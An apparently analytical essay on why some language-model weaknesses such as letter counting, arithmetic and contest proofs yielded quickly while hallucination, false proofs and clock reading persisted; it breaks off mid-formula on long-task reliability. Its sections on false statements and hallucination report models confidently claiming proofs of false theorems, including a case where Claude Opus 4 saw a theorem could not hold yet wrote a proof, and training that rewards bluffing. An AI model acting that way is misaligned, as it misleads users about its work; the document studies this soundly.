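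The researchers then chose words and letters so that length, repeated letters and the letter in question no longer predicted the answer. The accuracy of the best guessing rule fell to 40.4%, and with three solved examples in the prompt, 14 of the 16 models beat it, by up to 25.9 percentage points. Most of the models were therefore using some information about the letters, but even the best scored only about 66%.

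Practical tasks show how much models gain from writing out their steps. *SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tests models with 1,700 items across ten tasks that depend on individual characters, such as hiding digits in card numbers and reading maps drawn in text. The researchers kept the reasoning simple so that errors would mostly come from misreading characters. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on selected tasks, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of tables that lined up.

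| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low effort | o4-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the final text from a log of keystrokes | 0 | 100 | 0 | 94 | 95 | 98 |
| Convert DNA, RNA or protein sequences | 32 | 97 | 77 | 85 | 86 | 98 |
| Mask digits in phone, card and ID numbers | 59 | 98 | 54 | 96 | 86 | 88 |
| Answer questions about a Sokoban game map | 48 | 98 | 79 | 99 | 74 | 89 |
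| Find diagonal lines on a Gomoku board | 34 | 94 | 30 | 81 | 42 | 97 |
| Restore text with look-alike characters swapped in | 79 | 91 | 70 | 77 | 20 | 47 |
| Encode or decode a cipher | 25 | 40 | 30 | 43 | 14 | 38 |
| Draw an aligned table | 21 | 36 | 41 | 24 | 34 | 59 |

The reasoning models GPT-5 and R1 did far better than GPT-4 and V3 on most tasks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ in much besides reasoning, but DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base model, so comparing V3 with R1 is more informative. The cleanest comparison is between two settings of o4-mini, which differ only in how much the model can reason. The high-effort setting raised its score on diagonal lines from 42% to 97% and more than doubled its score on look-alike characters.

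Reaching this accuracy takes a great deal of text. On the Sokoban maps, GPT-5 used 891 tokens, compared with 44 for GPT-4. R1 spelled out the Gomoku board character by character in its reasoning, a remedy that Xu and Ma had to request in a prompt in 2024. The models had learned to do this unprompted, but they had not necessarily become better at reading tokens.

GPT-5 got only 40% of the ciphers completely right, although its output was on average 96% similar to the correct text. Exact marking lowers scores on long outputs because a single error makes the whole answer wrong. Writing out steps did not consistently help with aligned tables, and R1 scored lower on them than V3.

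Small models gained much less. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning did worse than the ordinary version on most tasks. When Shuyang Hou and colleagues forced it to reason for a set number of tokens on the biological sequences, its results peaked at about 2,048 tokens and then declined as it went back over work it had already done.

### Whether developers fixed only the famous examples

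A company whose chatbot is mocked online for miscounting the letters in "strawberry" can train it on that word without fixing the underlying weakness. Screenshots in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* support the suspicion that some companies did this, since chatbots that had learned to answer the plain question could still miscount the letters in a made-up word. The screenshots come from a handful of attempts to trip the models up, so they show that failures were easy to find, but not how common they were.

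Results on new items suggest that models did more than memorise answers. A program generated the tasks in SubTokenTest, so a model could not have memorised the keystroke logs or game boards on which GPT-5 scored between 94% and 100%. Xu and Ma had also brought GPT-4o close to 100% on random English words by asking it to write out its steps. Memorised replies can still hide a weakness when models answer quickly, but they don't explain the results of large models that have room to spell the words out.

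Long strings remain harder than familiar words. When replacing letters in strings made from 13 possible letters, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a mistake in half of the strings that were 21 letters long, a length at which a careful person would rarely make one. GPT-5 reached 167 letters before its accuracy fell that low, so the length a model can handle varies widely even among models released in the same year. Counting letters may be somewhat easier than replacing them.

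Models also do worse outside English. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TASE*, tested more than 30 models on ten tasks in English, Chinese and Korean, including counting characters, restoring altered ones and recognising a character drawn as a grid of dots. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 86.71% in English, 69.12% in Chinese and 67.83% in Korean. GPT-4.1 scored 39.89%, 27.87% and 25.75%. The researchers attribute the gap to the smaller share of Chinese and Korean in training text, to tokenizers designed for alphabets, and to the way these scripts build characters out of parts.

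People averaged 89.24% over the whole benchmark, compared with 65.60% for o3. The o3 average is lower than all three of its language scores, so the averages must cover different tasks or weight them differently, and the exact gap between o3 and people is uncertain. The strongest models came close to people at counting how often a character or word occurs in a text, but o3 scored only 31.60% at rearranging a sequence so that no item kept its original neighbours.

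Zhao and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated problems with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek used for R1. The model improved on several of the tasks, but no model matched people across all ten tasks and three languages.

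## Explanations of why some weaknesses yield quickly

Models reached high scores in arithmetic, letter counting and contest mathematics at different times and by different means. The table gives the dates, with two rows for contest mathematics because models could find correct final answers well before they could write acceptable proofs.

| Weakness | First measured | Targeting visible | Near ceiling | What developers did |
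|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with long numbers | 2020: GPT-3 gets 29% of two-digit products right | 2021: training on written steps; 2023: Python in ChatGPT | 2025 with code; without tools, only for shorter numbers | Written steps, then code |
| Counting letters | 2024: GPT-4o gets 82% of random words right | February 2025: Anthropic's system prompt | 2024, when the prompt asks for steps | Spelling words out, numbering the letters, code |
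| Contest problems, final answer only | 2021: the best model scores 6.9% on MATH | 2022: Minerva's technical training; 2024: o1 | January 2025 on a sample of MATH (R1, 97%); August 2025 on the AIME (GPT-5, 95%) | Written steps, technical text, voting, reinforcement learning on checkable answers |
| Contest proofs | March 2025: the best earlier model scores about 5% on the USAMO | July 2024: AlphaProof; July 2025: Gemini Deep Think | March 2026 on the USAMO (GPT-5.4, 95%) | Models that judge proofs, repeated revision, reinforcement learning |

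The targeting dates mark the first public sign of an effort, which may have begun earlier. The measured time also depends on the starting point. MATH took about two and a half years from Minerva, longer than the two-year limit for a collapse, while the AIME took eleven months from o1. Letter counting is an exception to the usual order, because GPT-4o counted letters almost perfectly with written steps in 2024, before Anthropic's prompt gave the first public sign that a developer was working on the problem.

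Models might improve quickly at a task because a program can check the answers, because laboratories choose to train on it, because the task splits into steps that models can already do, or because models are improving at nearly everything.

### The verifier's law

Jason Wei, who earlier led the work on chain-of-thought prompting, argues in his July 2025 post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He expects AI to solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to check.

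Wei reasons that neural networks learn through many small adjustments, and learn fastest when they can make many of them and each reflects an accurate judgment of the model's attempts. He lists five properties that make this possible. The table applies them to the way developers and testers marked each task.

| Property | Arithmetic and letter counting | Final-answer contests | Proof contests |
|---|---|---|---|
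| Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but partial credit needs a marking scheme |
| Fast: checking a solution takes seconds | Yes, with a program | Yes, with an answer key | Not for people; faster with a model as judge |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Only with models as judges |
| Low noise: the check closely tracks quality | Yes | Mostly, but bad reasoning can reach a right answer | Poor in March 2025, much better a year later |
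| Continuous reward: solutions to one problem are easy to rank | No, unless the program also counts correct digits | No | Partly, through marks from 0 to 7 |

Arithmetic and letter counting have all of Wei's properties except a continuous reward. Wei notes that most benchmarks also lack one, but that averaging right and wrong answers over many problems makes up for it. Proof contests fit the properties least well, mainly because model graders were very unreliable in early 2025.

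Arithmetic appears to be a difficult case for Wei's explanation. In his essay, he contrasts tasks that are much easier to check than to solve, such as Sudoku, with tasks that take about as much work to check as to solve. Adding two 900-digit numbers is one of the latter, since a person checking the sum has to add all 900 columns again. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) similarly reports that having language models check solutions brought larger gains on Sudoku than on matrix products, where a verifier has no shortcut.

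The need to check answers did not hold back training on arithmetic, because ordinary software could do the checking instead of a person or a language model. Such software adds two 900-digit numbers in well under a millisecond. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes the general case. If each input x has exactly one correct output f(x), a checker can compute f(x) and compare it with the model's answer. When f is quick to compute, solving and checking both take little compute.

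Developers can make answers easier to check by preparing an answer key in advance. Wei points out that a key makes it trivial to check the final answer to a competition problem. A program that generates sums can also record the answers. *RLVE* (2025) describes training environments in which one program generates problems, such as lists to sort, and another marks the answers. A difficulty setting makes the lists longer. Letter-counting problems could be generated and marked in the same way.

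None of Wei's five properties concerns how hard a task is to solve. Training needs checks that take little effort in absolute terms, and a task can have such checks even if solving it takes little more effort than checking it.

The law is less useful for explaining when a weakness yields. A program could check a product as easily in 2020 as in 2025, yet GPT-2 XL failed to multiply three-digit numbers after 90 million examples. Wei's wording allows for this, because it covers only tasks that are possible to solve. But in 2023 nobody knew whether a transformer could learn long multiplication. If we treat every failure as proof that the task was not yet possible, no failure can count against the law.

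Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them so far. He adds that hard-to-verify benchmarks struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because it leaves few such benchmarks for comparison. The benchmarks that models solved would nearly all be easy to verify, whatever made them solvable.

How much a verifier helps also depends on the model being trained. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, follows successive GPT models' attempts to reproduce an experiment, each with 14 requirements to meet. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed overall, although the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The post argues that the attempts in 2023 were so far from correct that a verifier would have found little difference between them.

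DeepSeek's training procedure has the same limit, since it learns nothing from a problem when all 16 attempts at it fail. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 16 is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^16

R1-Zero began with a score of 15.6% on the AIME. If every problem is equally hard, a model with that success rate has a 93% chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 attempts at a problem. The chance falls to 48% at a success rate of 4%, which was GPT-4's score on products of two four-digit numbers, and to under 2% at a success rate of 0.1%. A perfect verifier is therefore almost useless to a model that is nearly always wrong, unless the problems start easy or something else first raises the success rate.

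### What laboratories choose to train

Andrej Karpathy (2025) began from nearly the same idea in *Verifiability*, writing that traditional software easily automates what people can specify, while neural networks easily automate what people can verify. In his account, how well neural networks can automate a task depends on how far a model can "practice" it. The model must be able to start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each one.

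Karpathy had expanded his explanation by 20 April 2026, when he spoke at *AI Ascent 2026*, a conference held in San Francisco by the venture-capital firm Sequoia. According to the transcript *Andrej Karpathy: From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026), he attributed the unevenness of models to "some kind of combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care.'" His example was chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. He attributed the improvement to a huge amount of chess data in the pretraining set, though many people had taken it for general progress. He had read about the data on the internet, so the example is second-hand.

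Ten days later, Karpathy (2026) wrote on X that revenue and market size dictate what the leading laboratories put into reinforcement learning. He was "still not 100% satisfied" with the explanation.

A more precise-looking version, in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* on Karpathy's blog, gives a jump in capability as roughly verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. A language model wrote that summary from his posts and the transcript of the talk, and Karpathy says he read it and found no glaring mistakes. In the talk he discusses each factor but does not multiply them. Multiplying them implies that a single factor near zero brings the whole result close to zero.

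A formula that multiplies by economic value predicts almost no improvement in letter counting, because hardly anyone would pay for a chatbot that counts the r's in "strawberry". Yet large models that write out their steps now count letters well, and Anthropic wrote an instruction for exactly this task. Public ridicule is a more likely motive than revenue. The explanation that "labs care" covers ridicule, but it is hard to test because it also covers almost any other reason a company might have.

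Economic value helps explain why developers addressed weak arithmetic by giving chatbots tools rather than training models to calculate. Businesses need correct totals but have little reason to care whether the model or a Python program computed them. ChatGPT gained the ability to run Python in 2023. The methods that taught GPT-2 Small to multiply nine-digit numbers in a single pass had no obvious market, and no company has announced using them in a chatbot.

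Multiplication also suggests that data coverage alone is not always enough to fix a weakness. Dziri's team trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million worked multiplication problems, and the model still failed on problem sizes missing from its training data. The format of the data mattered more than the amount. Coverage better explains the progress on contest problems, where Minerva's extra technical text and the mathematics in DeepSeek's pretraining data probably both helped. Letter counting is an intermediate case, because ordinary text seldom spells out a token. Karpathy's nanochat needed spelling exercises before it could count letters.

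Contest mathematics fits his account best. Answers are easy to check, training text contains plenty of examples, and laboratories cared about the results, although few customers need olympiad answers. In a December 2025 review reposted by MarketNews, Karpathy writes that laboratory teams inevitably build training environments close to popular benchmarks. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who interviews AI researchers, describes a supply chain of companies that build such environments, for example to teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. These descriptions show that targeting is common, but neither Karpathy nor Patel says which laboratory trained on multiplication or spelling.

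### Steps that a model can already do

Another explanation is that a weakness yields quickly when the task splits into steps the model already performs reliably and can write down. Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting both depended on this. A verifier only checks whether an answer is right, but reinforcement learning seems to lead models to work in such steps without instruction. In a passage from the same review that Willison quotes, Karpathy says that models trained on checkable rewards "learn to break down problem solving into intermediate calculations".

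Multiplication is the best test of whether verifiability alone explains quick progress, because the steps can vary while the check stays the same. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small got 1% of five-digit multiplication problems right when trained on answers alone, and 100% when trained to write the partial products first. Verifiability alone would not predict this difference, since the network was the same size and a program could check the answers equally well in both cases.

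Shen and colleagues' model matched this score with no written working, but it wrote the product starting from the ones digit, so each digit could still serve as a step towards the next.

Letter counting can be split into two steps, spelling the word and keeping a tally. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 82% to nearly 100% when Xu and Ma asked it to write out the steps. Llama 3 reached only 70% even after they trained it on worked examples, perhaps because it did not reliably know which letters its tokens contained and so made mistakes in the spelling step.

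Contest problems are harder to fit into this account. Long multiplication has a standard procedure, but much of the work in a contest problem is often finding the right approach, such as a substitution, a division into cases or a clever rearrangement. Steps were clearly necessary, since reasoning models lost 52 to 82 percentage points when He and colleagues erased them. Models also had to choose the right steps, which reinforcement learning taught them to do by rewarding attempts that ended in a correct answer. Contest problems therefore yielded to a combination of decomposition and checking.

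Proofs are a harder case for the verifier's law. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that gains from reinforcement learning are "sharply concentrated in domains with a cheap, sound verifier", such as code with tests or formal proof. A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer. The AI company Harmonic used Lean, which is sound, to reach gold level on the 2025 IMO problems. But the OpenAI and Google systems that scored 35 points that year wrote their proofs in ordinary language, for which there is still no exact automatic check.

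A rough check can still work. NVIDIA's panel of model judges rejected most correct proofs in practice tests, but the system still scored enough for gold. Part of the reason may be that a judge can look for a mistake in each claim of a written proof without being able to find the proof itself.

Someone who accepts Wei's law could reply that proofs became verifiable just in time. By March 2026 model judges were much more accurate than a year earlier, and they were cheap enough to run thousands of times. OpenAI has not said how it judged proofs in 2025, so it may already have had a good verifier. The reply is reasonable, but it changes the law's meaning by treating verifiability as something developers can build, partly by training better models, rather than as a fixed property of a task. Karpathy took a similar position in his talk, saying that almost everything can become verifiable to some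 extent and suggesting a council of language models to judge writing.

Almost any task can be split into steps if they are described finely enough, so decomposition makes a real prediction only when someone measures the steps separately. This is possible for multiplication, where the prediction was only partly right. The accuracy of Patil and colleagues' two best models fell much faster with length than a fixed error rate per step would predict.

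### General progress

Targeting may also have mattered less than it seems. Better training may have improved reasoning of every kind, including arithmetic and letter counting. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites evidence from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. METR found that the length of task models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with broadly similar rates in nine benchmark domains. Its figures from January 2026 put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also reports that scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose 48.9 percentage points in one year.

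Gains on tasks that companies don't advertise are more persuasive than gains on famous ones. DeepSeek describes training R1 by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming. But in SubTokenTest, R1 worked out the text produced by a log of keystrokes 94% of the time, while V3, built on the same base model, never did. DeepSeek may have trained R1 on more than it described. If it didn't, the habit of writing out steps carried over from mathematics to letters. That would explain how models got better at counting letters without any company working on it.

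General improvement can also make a weakness seem to collapse suddenly because of how testers score answers. If they mark a product wrong whenever one digit is wrong, progress stays hidden until nearly every digit is right. Bai and colleagues' failing model got about 80% of digits correct but fewer than 1% of products. The post about the experiment with 14 requirements reports the same effect across three years of models.

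Size alone, however, did not fix multiplication. GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-3 in almost every respect but still got only 4% of four-digit products right. In one experiment, GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model, got all of them right after training targeted at multiplication. By 2026, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% right in a single pass, but outsiders cannot tell whether this came from general training or from arithmetic drills.

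In contest mathematics, there is almost no difference between targeting the weakness and making general progress. Reasoning training consists largely of problems whose answers a program can check, and mathematics is one of the main sources of such problems. A laboratory trying to improve general reasoning will therefore train heavily on contest-style problems. OpenAI described its 2025 olympiad model as general-purpose, while Google described preparing specifically for the IMO, yet both scored 35 points.

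Similar rates of progress across many tests don't settle the matter either, because they could come from a rise in a single general ability or from developers building training environments similar to each benchmark, as Karpathy says they do. In his chess example, a gain that many people attributed to general ability may have come from the training data.

### Explaining outcomes that are already known

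One objection to all four explanations is that people proposed or refined them after seeing most of the results. Laboratories seldom publish which weaknesses they work on, so observers have to infer it. The evidence of targeted work is good for proofs, because Google described its preparation for the IMO and NVIDIA released its training data. OpenAI disclosed that it trained o1 with reinforcement learning, but not which problems it used. For arithmetic, the code tool is public but the training is not.

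Letter counting is the least documented of these weaknesses. Anthropic's system prompt shows that one company cared about the problem. The suspicion that others trained on the "strawberry" question rests on a few screenshots. Karpathy said in his talk that models now patch the question, but he qualified this with "I think". The transcript on his blog, which a language model cleaned up, omits those words and presents the fix as fact.

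It is circular to explain a weakness's quick disappearance by laboratories' attention if the speed is the only evidence of that attention. The claim that attention speeds up progress could then never be proved wrong. Testing the claim requires independent evidence of attention, such as a published training method, a system prompt or a job advertisement.

These cases are also famous because the weaknesses collapsed, so a property they all share may be just as common among weaknesses that persisted. If developers worked on 100 weaknesses, all of them easy to verify, and 20 collapsed within two years, anyone who studied only those 20 might credit verifiability for the result, although it had not been enough for the other 80. The same problem affects explanations based on decomposition and training attention.

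This objection does not apply to experiments that change one thing at a time, so the comparison between answers with and without steps is stronger evidence than the timeline. Deng and colleagues trained the same kind of model both ways and measured the difference, which did not require knowing which weaknesses would become famous. No comparable experiment varies a laboratory's attention or the economic value of a task.

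Predictions made in advance would also help test Wei's law. He published it in July 2025, after most of the gains in arithmetic, letter counting and final-answer contests. Only proofs still had far to go on ordinary public models. They rated lowest on his five properties, yet proof scores reached the ceiling within a year. One case is not enough to refute the law, especially since model judges improved so much in that time.

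*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores work tasks on how feasible it would be to train a model on them by reinforcement learning. Each task gets eight ratings from 1 to 10, which combine into an index from 0 to 100, and tasks that require a physical body score zero. The scores cover 894 occupations, and most of the outcomes are still unknown, so later measurements could provide a larger test of whether high-scoring tasks yield sooner than the rest.

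## The explanations tested on weaknesses that resisted

All four explanations of quick progress came from weaknesses that shrank quickly, so they also need testing on weaknesses that did not. Models still often invent facts, claim to prove false statements, misread clocks and diagrams, and fail at long tasks. Developers knew about each problem, but their efforts to fix them varied. Recorded work on invented facts goes back to 2022, while there is almost no sign that the large companies worked on clock reading. The main tests of false proofs and clock reading date only from 2025 and 2026, so developers may just need more time to fix these two weaknesses.

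### Claiming to prove false statements

BrokenArXiv, a test by the MathArena team, is the closest comparison with contest proofs because it covers the same subject and the same models. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes how Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the abstracts of new mathematics papers, extracts a result from each and writes a plausible statement that contradicts it, for instance by reversing an implication. Automatic filters and human reviewers cut about 300 candidates a month to about 50. The tested model is then told only to try to prove the statement.

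A language model grades the answers, giving two points if the tested model calls the statement false or admits that it has no proof, and none if it offers a proof. A model that proves an altered statement without acknowledging the change, for example by adding an assumption and calling it standard, gets one point, or none if the altered statement still contradicts the paper. The table compares the results with the same models' proof scores at the 2026 USAMO, all in percent.

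| Model | USAMO 2026 | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.7 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2 | 13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 4.5 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 44.6 | 9.2 |

GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs but got little more than a third of the points on BrokenArXiv, which tests whether models avoid claiming to prove false statements. Wei's verifier's law would predict the opposite, because BrokenArXiv is much easier to mark than an olympiad. Any proof of a false statement must be wrong, so the judge only has to check whether the model claims to have one. The MathArena team checked the judge by hand and found it almost perfectly accurate.

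The models might fail because they can't tell that the statements are false, or because they go along with the request anyway. To help separate these causes, the MathArena team ran two variants on the 56 statements from March 2026. In one, the model saw both the false version and the true original, and had to judge whether a statement was true or false. In the other, the model criticised and revised its own proof up to twice, as in the loop that reached gold level on the 2025 IMO problems. The table gives the scores in percent.

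| Model | Proving the false statement | Proving it, with self-criticism | Judging the false statement | Judging the true original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 34.8 | 60.7 | 81.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 12.1 | 12.5 | 49.1 | 63.4 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 7.1 | 27.8 | 41.1 | 52.7 |

Random guessing would get half of the true-or-false questions right, so the last two columns make sense only together. If every reply gave a verdict, Step 3.5 Flash accepted 53% of the true statements and 59% of the false ones, which suggests that it could not tell them apart. Gemini accepted 81% of the true statements and 39% of the false ones. Gemini evidently had some ability to recognise a false statement, but made little use of it when the prompt asked for a proof.

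Self-criticism helped two of the three models, though none exceeded 35%. The MathArena team read the attempts and found that models mostly tried to repair the flawed proof instead of rejecting the statement. Repeated self-criticism works on olympiad problems because each one has a solution to reach.

There is little evidence that developers targeted this weakness, though Anthropic knew about it by May 2025. *System card* (Taucher, 2025), a post on a forum for Lean users, quotes the company's account of a training transcript in which Claude Opus 4 worked out that a theorem could not be true, but wrote a plausible-looking proof without saying so. That spring, Petrov and colleagues found that models tested on the 2025 USAMO almost never said that they lacked a proof. Neither observation shows that anyone trained models to stop doing this.

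A second test supports the same conclusion. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* describes SOOHAK, for which 64 mathematicians wrote 439 new problems. Of these, 99 contain a contradiction or lack a needed assumption, and a model gets credit for them only if it names the flaw. No model reached 50% on the flawed problems. The open model GLM-5 came closest, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the Qwen3 models stayed below 3%. The researchers call detecting flawed problems a target that current models "do not directly address".

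SOOHAK is also evidence against general progress as an explanation. Larger models with more room to reason solved more of the ordinary problems but did not become correspondingly better at spotting the broken ones.

Training probably doesn't include false statements. NVIDIA's filter kept only problems that its general model sometimes solved, so it would remove every false statement, since none has a valid proof. For the same reason, DeepSeek's R1 procedure would teach a model nothing from them. Both methods could handle false statements if developers rewarded a model for rejecting them, and the cheap judge in BrokenArXiv shows that such a reward is feasible. Good false statements are harder to supply than arithmetic problems, since MathArena's pipeline yields only about 50 a month.

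GPT-5.5's results suggest that the weakness can shrink quickly. OpenAI released the model in April 2026, soon after GPT-5.4, and it scored 34 points higher than GPT-5.4 on BrokenArXiv but only three points higher on the USAMO. This difference looks more like the result of specific training than of a general gain in ability, although GPT-5.4's USAMO score had almost no room to rise. *Beyond Benchmarks* does not explain the improvement on BrokenArXiv.

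### Invented facts

Researchers call a model's confident false statement a hallucination. In the clearest cases, the model had no way of knowing the answer and gave one anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Developers have targeted hallucination. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, cite results from 2022 onwards in which reinforcement learning from human ratings, and later related methods, reduced it. They ask why it persists "despite extensive work on the problem", and their answer has two parts, one for each stage of training.

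The first part concerns pretraining. Imagine a classifier that sees a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and has to label each one. A language model can do this job if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's own rate of errors when it generates text, err, cannot be much lower than twice its error rate as a classifier, errᵢᵢᵥ:

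err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text; pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday. No classifier can then do better than chance, so errᵢᵢᵥ is about 1/2. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is about 1/364. Ignoring δ, the error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, the same as picking a date at random.

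The same argument covers facts that the training text states only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a freshly pretrained model will invent at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

The theorem does not force a finished chatbot to invent anything, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. The second part of the argument therefore concerns later training and testing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that is right with probability p expects p points from guessing and zero from abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer costs a point, the expected score from guessing is

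p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is positive only when p is above one half. A developer who trains a model to do well on ordinary benchmarks will therefore teach it to bluff, even while working separately to reduce hallucination.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) presents a test that penalizes wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and scores run from −100 to 100, with zero for a model that is wrong as often as it is right. In November 2025 the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

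The scores have risen fast since. Early in 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 33 points. By September, GPT-6 Astra led with 44. In October, the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dropped the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, but Gemini 4 Carbon still reached 54.

The company also publishes the share of questions that some models answer correctly, and how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. Because the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, we can roughly reconstruct how often the models were right and wrong. The two earlier models took the original version of the test, so their figures are not comparable with the later pair's.

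| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Original | 56 | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Original | 55 | 22 | 23 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 |

Figures from Artificial Analysis imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro knew no more than its predecessor but gave about half as many wrong answers, which doubled its net score. Guessing can therefore shrink in one release while knowledge stays the same. The later pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, fits the argument about grading even better. Claude Fable 5.1 would win by about nine points on a test that counts only right answers, but it loses on net score because it gave a wrong answer to roughly two thirds of the questions it did not get right.

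A model can also easily achieve a low hallucination rate without being useful. On Artificial Analysis's September list, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declined most of what it was asked. In October, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. Its net score is not among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

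Kalai and colleagues wrote that adding more hallucination tests would not be enough and that the field could solve the problem only by changing how the main benchmarks award points. The gains since November 2025 came while final-answer tests such as MathArena's still gave no points for admitting ignorance, so "only" may be too strong. But Fable 5.1's results show that a leading model can still guess most of the time.

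The missing property is clearest in comparison with letter counting. Kalai and colleagues also asked models how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK" and allowed no commentary. In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 always answered 2 or 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot did no better. A model can fix that mistake by spelling the word out, because the spelling contains the answer. Written reasoning cannot produce a birthday that the model never learned. The model can look the date up, just as it can use Python to multiply, or it can decline to answer, which the usual rewards discourage.

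### Clocks and diagrams

Reading an analog clock is much easier to check than a proof and needs no rare knowledge. A program can draw a clock showing any time and compare the model's reading with the right one. Alek Safar's test, ClockBench, uses 180 clocks in 36 designs, with Roman or Arabic numerals and various orientations. It has four questions for each clock, or 720 in total. The model has to read the clock or say that it shows an impossible time, then add or subtract time, rotate a hand, and convert to other time zones.

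In ClockBench's first results, in 2025, five people averaged 89.1% and the best of 11 models got 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. An open Qwen model leads a later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, with 39.4%. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), reports that the best model had reached 50.1%.

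The leaderboard has an odd feature. Models that reason at length often did worse than their quicker relatives.

| Model family | Quicker version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 39.4 (Instruct) | 14.4 (Thinking) |
| GPT-5 | 32.8 (Chat) | 11.1 (High) |

The versions probably differ in more than the length of their reasoning, so the table doesn't prove that thinking does harm. But it is evidence against the idea that written steps would fix clock reading as they fixed letter counting. A model can write out the letters of "strawberry" and then work from them. With a clock, it first has to judge the angle of each hand from the picture, and if it misjudges an angle, all the later steps start from a wrong number. ClockBench suggests a similar cause, that the task requires reasoning about the image itself rather than a description of it.

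MathArena's results on Math Kangaroo, a multiple-choice contest for schoolchildren, support this. The team translated 168 problems from the 2025 contest and gave each to the models as a single picture containing the text, the drawing and the five options. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports scores of 94.9% for GPT-5.5, 92.5% for GPT-5.4, 89.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 72.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had answered the 2026 AIME almost perfectly, although people find the AIME far harder. With five options, a model that guessed whenever it was stuck would reach 72.3% by solving about 65% of the problems. The errors clustered on problems that a person would solve by looking, where the models seem to put the picture into words first.

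The best Kangaroo score is too close to 95% for the difference to be meaningful with 168 problems, so this weakness has mostly disappeared on school puzzles. Models do worse on harder diagrams. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, tests them on professional charts such as survival curves and contour maps. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 71.6% and GPT-6 Astra has 71%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45%. Surge AI has an interest in showing gaps, but its results are consistent with the others, which show that models are getting better at reading images and still have room to improve.

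Academic groups have substantially improved models' clock reading by fine-tuning them on photographs of clocks, but no large developer appears to have announced similar work. Conde, one of the researchers behind a clock-reading study covered by IEEE Spectrum (2025), called for extensive training and testing on varied images, which suggests that he did not think developers had done enough. On this evidence, developers could easily have targeted clock reading but mostly didn't.

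### Reliability on long tasks

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR, which measures tasks by the time a skilled person needs for them, arrives at its time horizons. METR runs each model about eight times on each task in three collections, times people on the same tasks, and fits a curve that gives the chance of success as a function of the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. We can write the curve as

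P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

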